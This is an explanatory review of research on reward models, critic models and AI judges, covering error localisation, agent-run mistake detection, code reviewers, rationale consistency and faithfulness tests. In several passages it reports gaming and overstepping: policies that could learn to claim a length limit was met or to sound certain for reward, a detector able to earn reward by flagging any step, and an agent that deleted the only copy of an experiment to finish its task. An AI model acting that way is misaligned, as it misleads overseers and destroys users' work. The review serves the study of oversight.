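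Better figures than these exist. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on human step labels do better than theirs, and Gadetsky and colleagues say theirs may trail the best of those models. But human labels are scarcest for hard problems, where models trained without them are also weakest.

Results can look much better when the errors are planted. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution, then looked for the place where its model's reward dropped most. The best model came within seven tokens of the change 86.1% of the time, but chance would have achieved 56% because the solutions are short. The more impressive result is that it came within one token 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance. However, the training data also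 included deliberately corrupted solutions, so the test may be weak evidence of how well the model locates mistakes that a policy makes by itself.

A reward model can rank solutions well even if it locates errors poorly. When Jia and colleagues used their models to pick the best of several solutions, the policy's accuracy averaged 55.2% with the weakest-step model and 53.8% with the one trained on sampled continuations. The weakest-step model led by only 1.4 points here, compared with twelve points at finding errors. Gadetsky and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their unsupervised model picked a right answer from eight candidates 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical model trained on human step labels. A developer could therefore be satisfied with a reward model's rankings even if it regularly marked the wrong step.

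Whether step scores show what drives the final score also depends on how they are combined. Gadetsky and colleagues rank solutions by the score of the last step, which worked marginally better than multiplying all the step scores. With this method, changing an earlier score would not change the ranking. The last score may still reflect an early mistake, because the model has read the whole solution by then, but the displayed scores don't show whether it does. If the scores were multiplied, every one of them would help determine the result.

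### Where agents go wrong

An agent works through a task by acting on files, programs or websites, sometimes for hundreds of steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Each step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response, and only the thought and action can be mistaken. A step counts as a mistake if it is a decision that changes something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and takes the run off any path that could still solve the task.

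This definition mixes whether the step was right (the second condition) with whether the task can still succeed (the third). The annotators can't have applied the third condition literally, because 343 runs succeeded despite a marked mistake.

Two annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first mistake matters because mistakes spread. In software tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. But in about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single first mistake, and the failure built up gradually. A judge that had to name a step in those runs would have no clear place to mark, like an evaluator who has to mark a missing word in a translation.

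Rahman and colleagues asked six general-purpose models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software tasks, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3% on computer use, by GPT-5.5. On the science tasks, where failed runs averaged only 12 steps, GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%. The models often came close to the right step. When the researchers accepted any answer within three steps of it, GPT-5.5 rose from 21.9% to 48.7% on software. Failed software runs averaged 28 steps, so a near miss could still save a person time if they knew to check the neighbouring steps.

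The judges also differed in how readily they reported a failure. GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 31.7%, so a person using it would see few flags and might take the lack of them as a sign that a run had succeeded.

### A reward for finding mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. Only about 9% of the steps in their labelled runs were wrong, which makes it difficult to choose a reward. If the reward required every label to be right, Scout would almost never earn it on a long run. If it averaged the accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps, Scout could do fairly well without finding any wrong steps.

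Instead, they multiplied the recall on correct steps by the recall on wrong steps. The table shows the effect for an imaginary run with 36 correct steps and 4 wrong ones.

| Scout's labels | Recall on correct steps | Recall on wrong steps | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Every step wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Catches 1 mistake, wrongly flags 9 steps | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

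The third set of labels scores no higher than the first on the average of the two recalls, but it scores higher on their product, which is zero whenever either recall is zero.

On a failed run, the product makes up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depends on whether Scout recognises that the run contains a mistake. A run without mistakes has no wrong steps to recall, so Scout gets the full reward for labelling every step as correct. Since 55% of the labelled runs had no mistakes, a model that labelled every step in every run as correct would still get a good deal of reward overall. But training doesn't favour this strategy, because the method compares several responses to the same run. On a failed run, a response that labels every step as correct gets no reward, so any response that catches a mistake beats it. However, Scout can still get the 30% on a failed run by flagging any step,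 even one that was fine.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges, though they give no figures for this in the text. They also tested its reliability by having it read several attempts at each task and choose one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks, its choices raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the rate rose from 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone to 78.0% with Scout. But Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% by itself, so the gain over the best single agent was 1.2 points.

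These gains don't show that locating mistakes made the agents more reliable. The researchers chose attempts using Scout's probability that the whole run was correct, and ignored which step it flagged. They compared its choices with those of general-purpose models. Comparing Scout with a model of the same size trained only on whether each run succeeded would have been a fairer test of the step labels.

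Step labels can also miss serious harm. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment and then completed its task, so the benchmark counted the run as solved. A model judge flagged 65 actions as unsafe across the runs, 54% of them in steps that the annotators had labelled correct. Even a perfect detector of first mistakes, as this study defines them, would have missed those actions.

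### When the evidence is missing or wrong

If a problem includes an image, a low step score may mean that the policy reasoned badly, or that the policy or the judge misread the image. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, describe a reward model that approved a fluent step about a cylindrical hole that wasn't in the figure. Their remedy, visual premise verification, separates the two problems. The policy writes beside each step the visual fact that the step relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or states that it relies on none. Another model reads the image once and lists the facts it finds there. A program compares the claims with the list and calculates a reliability $r$ between 0 and 1. The rewards of steps that rely on the image, which run from −1 to 1, are then multiplied by

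$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(r - 0.5)}}$$

A reliability of 0.9 leaves 98% of the reward, and 0.1 leaves about 2%. Because the reliability $r$ is a geometric mean, one wholly unsupported claim can bring it close to zero. Every step that relies on the image then loses its score, even if the step is sound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which makes the adjusted scores a poor guide to which claim was false.

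Their more useful result for this question comes from changing the evidence. They took solutions with labelled steps from VisualProcessBench and measured how well their judge separated correct from incorrect steps, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of step.

| What the judge received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and list of facts | 67.46 |
| Image alone | 64.14 |
| Image and an empty list | 62.11 |
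| Image and shuffled facts | 59.82 |
| List of facts without the image | 54.93 |
| Neither | 48.23 |

The judge clearly used the image, since removing it lowered performance by 12.5 points even when the list of facts remained. It also relied on the list when the list was wrong, doing worse with shuffled facts than with none. When Wang and colleagues altered a random share of the listed facts, performance fell steadily as that share grew. Their "drop-facts" variant scored only 35.77, but they don't explain why losing some facts should lower performance so much more than having none, so I would set that figure aside.

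Multiplying by $\alpha$ can't explain these differences, because this test counts a step as correct if its reward is above zero, and multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign. The differences must come from the judge's input.

This is stronger than a correlation because the researchers changed the evidence and watched the scores change. It shows that scores depend on the evidence on average across a whole benchmark, but not that a particular low score came from the fact listed beside that step. Showing that would take a deletion test on the step itself. When annotators checked the lists for 534 problems, they found that 82% of the facts were right, so an overseer who trusted them all would have been misled by nearly one in five.

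The method also depends on the policy to declare which steps rely on the image. In 415 solutions, the policies left 5.9% of these steps undeclared. The rate was 10.6% for the smallest policy and 1.2% for the largest. Wang and colleagues didn't train these policies on the scores. A policy trained on them might learn to declare fewer steps, because an undeclared step keeps its full reward.

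## Written critiques and the reasons judges give

A mark on a wrong step shows where a judge objects, but the reader still has to work out why. A written critique states the objection and can also describe something that is missing. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary that places a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique gives information that a highlight on "medieval kingdom" would not: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

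### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to imitate critiques that people had written of summaries. They asked reviewers to find as many flaws as possible in new summaries, and showed some of the reviewers eight model-written critiques. Those reviewers found about 50% more flaws than the reviewers who saw no critiques.

To check whether assisted reviewers were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers' critiques, so the help added few invalid critiques.

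Saunders and colleagues also trained the same models to predict whether a summary had any flaws, so they could compare what a model detected with what it could describe. They found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models got larger, and concluded that large models may detect flaws they don't describe. So a judge's score can reflect a flaw that its critique omits, even if nobody trained the judge to hide anything.

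OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Training had four main steps:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
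2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them.
3. A reward model learned to predict the ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

CriticGPT is therefore a policy trained on a reward model, and it could have learned to write critiques that merely impress contractors. The planted bugs reduced this risk because the contractors knew of at least one bug that a good critique had to mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

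CriticGPT attaches each comment to a passage it quotes from the answer, so its critiques are also localized judgments. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. However, an earlier reviewer had already caught all of these bugs, so the result gives little evidence about bugs that people tend to miss. Contractors preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, which were harder to spot.

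### Coverage and false alarms

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints, much more often than people did. A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. For each answer they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

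Raising $\lambda$ increased the average number of quoted passages from two to five. The same code has the same bugs at every setting, so a reader can't use the number of comments to measure how bad the code is. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for collecting training data.

They also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams' critiques covered more of the serious problems than those of contractors working alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of contractors working alone. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing CriticGPT's poor comments.

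The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Most of these answers didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly low. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group and its critiques may have swayed some reviewers. Still, it suggests that human ratings used in training contain errors that a critic can expose.

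McAleese and colleagues tested short pieces of code and didn't study bugs spread across many lines, which are hard to attach to one quotation. They also didn't test their assumption that better critiques would lead to better-trained policies.

### Reviewers that run the code

OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer as part of its Codex models, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. The reviewer can read all of a project's files and run code to test a suspicion, whereas most earlier reviewers saw little more than the changed lines. GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it these two abilities.

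*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why running code helps. An agent had to make Django, a web framework, reject any value other than true or false for a certain setting. It added a check that the value was in `(True, False)`. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check let 1 through. A reviewer could easily approve that line after reading it, but a single test would expose the mistake.

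Guo and colleagues gave six language models different kinds of evidence about patches written by GPT-5.4 and asked them to accept or reject each patch. When given an organised but unverified list of requirements and possible omissions, the reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more correct patches. On a small set of 32 cases, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches and 86% of the correct ones. When given the results of the official tests, five of the six models caught more defects and rejected fewer correct patches. Those tests had also determined which patches counted as defective, so this result is an upper limit. With automatic code checks and model-generated tests instead, the system caught 76% of defects but still rejected 66% of correct patches.

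These reviewers were models, and people may respond differently. Still, the result suggests that a plausible list of objections can make a reviewer more suspicious without making them better at telling good work from bad.

OpenAI's reviewer is meant to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

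Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. If a bug would waste an hour later, a comment is worth making when it has more than a 27% chance of being right. For a bug that would waste 10 minutes, the threshold is 80%. A typo that would waste 2 minutes isn't worth mentioning even if the reviewer is certain.

Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. For checks used in training they prefer the opposite balance, and they warn against using one model for both purposes. This tradeoff complicates a rule that reward models must show which parts of an output drive their scores, since displaying every objection that affected a score would give people many false alarms to deal with, while filtering the objections would hide some of what affected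 it.

### What authors do with the comments

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% on pull requests (code changes submitted for review) written entirely by Codex and 53% on those written by people. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, but the two groups of pull requests may also differ in other ways.

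Whether a comment led to a change doesn't settle whether the comment was right. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalls thinking that a comment was wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. An outside overseer of a reward model would usually be in that position.

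Other figures on code reviewers are no easier to interpret:

- Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on GitHub and counted 71% as useful. In most cases this meant that a person had marked the discussion as resolved, which doesn't require a change to the code. When developers explained why they had left a comment unresolved, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the design was deliberate.
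- Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes agents that try to confirm a suspected bug before reporting it. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but an engineer who silently ignores a bad comment doesn't affect that figure.
- Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects accepted 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. They attribute much of the gap to irrelevant AI comments. But they measured irrelevance only in abandoned pull requests, so they can't show that accepted ones received better comments.

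Trębacz and colleagues regard over-reliance as a serious risk because teams could treat a review without comments as proof that code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz says that some developers have already begun to do this. The inference is especially poor when the reviewer is designed to stay silent about doubtful cases.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge can reach the right verdict and still give poor reasons. Developers usually train generative reward models on the verdict alone, so a judge gets full reward for choosing the better answer, whatever reasons it gives. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaJudge, a test of how well judges' reasons match those of human experts.

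The researchers began with pairs of answers for which experts had explained their preference. GPT-5 split each explanation into atomic reasons, single, specific points such as "Response A exceeds 100 characters". The judge under test listed its own reasons before giving a verdict. Another model scored how well each human reason matched each of the judge's reasons, from 0 to 1, and a program found the best one-to-one pairing. Without the one-to-one rule, a vague reason like "B follows the instructions better" could match several human reasons at once.

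Rationale Consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $S_k$ is the total score of the best pairing for comparison $k$, and $H_k$ is the number of human reasons.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips. The user set a limit of 100 and wanted the message to be that playing a game in advance relieves stress. The experts and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, preferred answer B.

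| Experts' reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |

On this comparison, o3 scored 3/4 and o3-mini scored 0/4. o3-mini's critique praised B's emoji, its clear labels, and its heading, which said the advertisements were under 100 characters. o3-mini didn't check the length. If the heading influenced the verdict, a policy trained on this judge could learn to claim that it had met a limit instead of meeting it.

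Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4 on Rationale Consistency. Two OpenAI models chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower than the other's.

The formula measures only recall, the share of the experts' reasons that a judge also gave, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the judge's reasons are wrong. A judge with three matching reasons and two invented ones scores the same as one with the same three matches and two valid points that the experts overlooked. A perfect score was sometimes impossible, because each model could give only a fixed number of reasons, such as five, while experts gave up to seven. A second expert probably wouldn't reach 1 either, given how much translation evaluators disagree about errors.

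Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. In the o3-mini example, the model seems to have judged by appearances, and nothing suggests that it was pretending.

### Rewarding the reasons

Wang and colleagues next trained judges on a reward that multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second measures how well the judge's reasons match the experts' reasons, and is higher when the matching reasons come earlier. If the experts gave four reasons and the judge's first three reasons match, the second number is 0.75. If the judge's third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is 0.36.

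The table compares this method with training on verdicts alone. The benchmark scores come from a judge with 30 billion parameters.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Consistency, same kind of data as in training | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale Consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
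| Accuracy on JudgeBench | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, but fell almost to zero when training also took the reasons into account. A developer who trains a judge only on verdicts and then shows its reasons to overseers may be giving them worse explanations than the model would have written before that training.

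The improvement in reasons mostly didn't carry over to creative writing, where Rationale Consistency rose by only 1.4 points and a different group of people had supplied the reference reasons. The judge may have learned more about which reasons one group of annotators tends to give than about how to evaluate answers.

Rewarding reasons also produced a somewhat better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with each of two judges and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests. On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons and 62.0% with the judge trained on verdicts. On the other prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

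*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about the effect on policies. It measures spurious correctness, the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. If a judge is right in 75 of 100 cases and its reasons fail the check in 30 of those 75, its spurious correctness is 40%. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the kinder answer, but only because it contains a bulleted list.

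Two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark (74.7% and 74.1%), but RRM-32B's spurious correctness was 59.0% and Qwen3-14B's was 40.0%. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose in both cases, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse at its actual tasks while the other improved, a difference that could not have been predicted from the judges' accuracy.

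They then trained new judges with R-Align, which rewards a judge only if its verdict is right and its reasons match the reference. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell from 40.0% to 29.2%, whereas training on verdicts alone raised it to 46.9%. The next table shows a policy's average score across eight benchmarks after training with each judge. The policy scored 53.9 before this training.

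| Judge used to train the policy | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained with R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The gains are modest and uneven. With the smaller R-Align judge, the policy scored lower on an instruction-following test than with the judge trained on verdicts (26.9 against 30.3). Lai and colleagues report that a score requiring both a right verdict and matching reasons correlated with the policies' results at 0.947, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. But they had only a handful of judges, several closely related, so adding a few more could change these correlations a lot.

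Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for two of the three benchmarks after being told the right verdict. For the third, HelpSteer3, it combined several people's comments into one explanation. It also decided whether each judge's reasons matched the reference. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of all the models tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, but this is less impressive because it was being compared with its own explanations.

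### Reciting a reason and using it

Wang and colleagues compare a judge's reasons with human reasons, and Lai and colleagues compare them with reasons that Gemini wrote or compiled. In both studies, a high score shows that the judge's reasons agree with the reference reasons, but not that they are faithful to what drove its verdict. If training has rewarded criticism of length, for example, a judge could prefer answer B because of its emoji but write that answer A is too long.

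One of Wang and colleagues' failed experiments shows that this concern is practical. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. The judge wrote its reasons first, so it could have based its verdict on them, but evidently it didn't have to. Rewarding both the reasons and the verdict gives the judge an incentive to make them consistent, but the judge can also do that by choosing a verdict on other grounds and then writing reasons to fit it.

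The judges' accuracy on JudgeBench rose by six points, which is some evidence that they learned more than how to recite approved reasons. Practice at finding specific faults probably improved how they evaluate answers. But the gain doesn't show that any particular stated reason decided a particular verdict. To find out, someone would have to shorten the advertisements in answer A, change nothing else, and see whether the judge's preference for B weakens.

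Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to reference explanations for a related reason. A judge's reasons can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on false claims. Their method, DeCert, instead checks whether the claims are supported, whether they cover the important differences between the answers, and whether they justify the verdict. It combines the three scores with a geometric mean, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 rather than the ordinary average of 0.63.

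Sun and colleagues also changed an important fact in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed to match. For a judge based on Llama 3.1, DeCert raised the share that did from 64.5% to 88.9% and cut the share that repeated a claim the edit had made false from 34.0% to 11.1%. A judge that only recited stock phrases would have done badly on this test. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish that the reasons reflect how the model decides. A judge could describe the edited answer accurately and still base its verdict on something else.

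## Testing whether the marked place drove the score

Nobody can tell whether marks are faithful just by reading them, but we can check more directly by changing the marked place, scoring the output again and seeing whether the score moves. Researchers have long tested text classifiers this way, and the same tests work on reward models.

### Remove it, keep it, repair it

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had highlighted the evidence for an answer, such as the phrases that make a film review negative. If a model highlights the same phrases, its highlights are plausible, but it may not have relied on them. DeYoung and colleagues therefore proposed two tests of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's output falls when the tester removes the highlighted part, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when the tester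 keeps only that part. For a reward model with score $s$, they become:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(\text{whole output}) - s(\text{output without the marked part})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(\text{whole output}) - s(\text{marked part alone})$$

If the marks faithfully explain a high score, removing the marked part should lower the score a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only that part should barely change it (sufficiency near zero). If the marks point to flaws, removing the marked part should raise the score, so comprehensiveness should be well below zero.

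A third test repairs the flaw and leaves everything else alone:

$$\text{repair effect} = s(\text{output with the flaw repaired}) - s(\text{whole output})$$

In an example with invented scores, a user asks when work on the Eiffel Tower began, when it opened and how tall it is. The policy answers: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think work began in 1887. It opened in 1899. It is 330 metres tall." The tower opened in 1889. The reward model gives the answer 3.0 out of 10 and marks the sentence with the wrong date, as a careful reviewer would.

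| Version of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 |
| Marked sentence removed | 3.2 |
| Marked sentence alone | 5.1 |
| Date corrected to 1889 | 3.3 |
| Hedge removed, wrong date left in | 7.4 |

Comprehensiveness is −0.2, so removing the marked sentence hardly raises the score. Sufficiency is −2.1, so the marked sentence doesn't produce the low score by itself. Correcting the date adds only 0.3 points, but removing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds 4.4. The mark is accurate and plausible, but the reward model was mostly penalising the hedge. A policy trained on these scores would learn to sound certain and would gain little reward for getting dates right.

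The removal test alone would have left some doubt. Deleting the marked sentence removes both the error and the opening date the user asked for, and the two effects on the score could have cancelled out. Correcting the error avoids this problem because the answer still contains a date.

Faithful marks can fail these tests too. Suppose a reward model gives 2 out of 10 to any program with a serious bug, and a program has two such bugs. Removing only one leaves the score at 2, although either bug is enough to cause that score. The tester would have to remove both to see the score change.

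Worthless marks can also pass. If a judge marks the whole answer, removing the unmarked parts changes nothing, so sufficiency is a perfect zero. An image judge that marks 176 of 256 cells, as VIEScore2 once did, gets some of the same advantage. A fair test therefore compares the judge's marks with random marks of the same size. When a method ranks every word instead of choosing a few, the tester must decide how many to remove. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) warns that this choice is tricky and can make results from different datasets incomparable.

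Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers mostly use such tests to show that a method is not faithful, by finding a case where it fails. That is also the safest way to use them on reward models. One clear failure, like the date above, shows that a mark can't be trusted as an explanation of the score, while a pass applies only to the change the tester tried.

### Calculating the marks

A developer can also use attribution methods to calculate which words mattered, without asking the judge. These methods give each part of the input a number for its influence on the output.

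*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to process reward models. It replaces one token of a solution with a meaningless filler token and defines the original token's influence as the resulting drop in reward:

$$I_i = R(\text{original}) - R(\text{token } i \text{ replaced by filler})$$

If replacing a token lowers the reward from 0.8 to 0.5, the token gets 0.3. The method then uses these numbers to divide the reward for each step among its tokens. A mark based on such a number is faithful in a narrow sense, because it reflects the measured effect of one specific change. But it doesn't show whether the word is wrong. It also has the two-bug problem, because if a solution contains the same mistake twice, replacing either copy may change the reward very little.

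Other methods are based on the model's internal calculations. Some use gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each word's internal representation. Others use attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word when it processes another. DeYoung and colleagues note that attention weights don't generally give faithful explanations, probably because the model has already mixed information from different words by the time it applies the weights.

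Images add another difficulty. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing attribution methods tend to rank words above the image regions that a vision-language model needed. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two methods listed no part of the image among the ten most influential inputs. Much of those lists consisted of answer letters, punctuation and words from the question. In another example, the model relied on an officer's cap. A method that measured only direct influence ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, but the cap ranked second when the researchers also counted its influence through the words of the model's reasoning.

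Yuan and colleagues tested their method by removing inputs in order of estimated influence and measuring how quickly the original response became unlikely. They then restored the inputs in the same order and measured how quickly the response's likelihood recovered. Their method outperformed earlier ones by 18.0% on removal and 7.1% on restoration. They studied answers to visual questions, not judges' scores. Still, a developer who used an older method to check an image judge could wrongly conclude that the marked region had no influence.

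### Answers with holes in them

The main objection to removal tests is that they give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) makes this point about images, arguing that a model's output is no longer reliable once enough of the image is missing. Reward models learn from complete answers. If a tester cuts a clause out of the middle of a sentence, the score may fall because the sentence is now broken, even if the clause contained the only error. The tester would then wrongly reject a faithful mark.

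One response, called soft erasure, is to weaken words without deleting them. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) randomly sets some of those numbers to zero, in a proportion that depends on the word's estimated importance. The sentence keeps its length and word order, and the less important words still contribute something.

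Huang and Chan (2026) showed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that soft erasure has a serious flaw of its own. In the version they examined, the chance of keeping a word equals its importance score, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random importance scores did better on the sufficiency test (0.132) than six established attribution methods (0.032 to 0.089), but they kept about 80 words on average, compared with 8 to 21 for the six methods.

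Huang and Chan's remedy is to make every method keep the same expected share of the text. They raise each method's importance scores to a power $\alpha$, which they choose so that the average comes out at a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the expected share from 50% to 36% without changing the words' ranking. The researchers repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and average the results.

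With this correction, random scores came last or nearly last on sufficiency, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, random scores did about as well as the real methods for one of the two language models, averaging 0.499 while the eight real methods ranged from 0.490 to 0.520. The real methods generally beat random scores only when the target was above half the text. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models needed more context to do the task or the methods had picked the wrong words. They also acknowledge that text with zeroed words still differs from natural text, so their correction makes comparisons fairer but doesn't fully answer the objection.

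Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid damaged text altogether. They ask how likely the model's response would be if one word of the prompt were unknown. To calculate this, they try every word in the model's vocabulary in that position, and weight each result by how likely the model considers that word given the rest of the prompt. The word's influence is

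$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with the word unknown})}$$

This method was tested on ordinary prompts, but it also suits a judge model that reads an answer in its prompt and writes a score. Suppose a judge writes "3" with a probability of 60% when it reads "1899", and 55% when the year is unknown. The second probability is an average over the words that could replace the year, weighted mostly towards those the model could expect to see there. The year's influence is then log(0.60/0.55), or about 0.09. If the second probability were 5%, the influence would be about 2.5. But the method handles only one token at a time, and it needs the model's probabilities, which are easy to get only for models that the tester runs locally.

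Repairs are the simplest answer to the objection, since a corrected sentence is still a normal sentence. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use a language model to write such edits. The language model is given two answers and the reward model's preference between them. It finds the words in one answer that are relevant to one of 15 qualities, such as clarity or harmlessness, and rewrites the answer by changing those words. The reward model then compares the new version with the other original answer.

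In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model prefers advice to revise bonding types and practise with a friend over a vague suggestion to read a book. Changing "bonding types" to "some things" lowers the preferred answer's score, but only changing "practise with a friend" to "copy from a friend" reverses the preference. Averaging the effects of such edits over many comparisons shows which qualities a reward model is most sensitive to, and requires only its scores. Jiang and colleagues didn't use the edits to check marks, but the procedure would be the same, with the edit confined to the marked words.

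A fluent edit can still mislead, because wording also affects reward models' scores. *Reward Auditor* (2025) changed how answers were expressed while keeping their core meaning, and found that many reward models became significantly less confident in their preferences. ArmoRM, an open reward model, was significantly affected by two of the ten kinds of change. So if a repair replaces a clumsy false sentence with an elegant true one, the score may rise because of the wording alone. The tester can check by also rewriting the marked sentence elegantly with the error left in. If that raises the score just as much, correcting the error didn't cause the increase.

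### Labels that shouldn't matter

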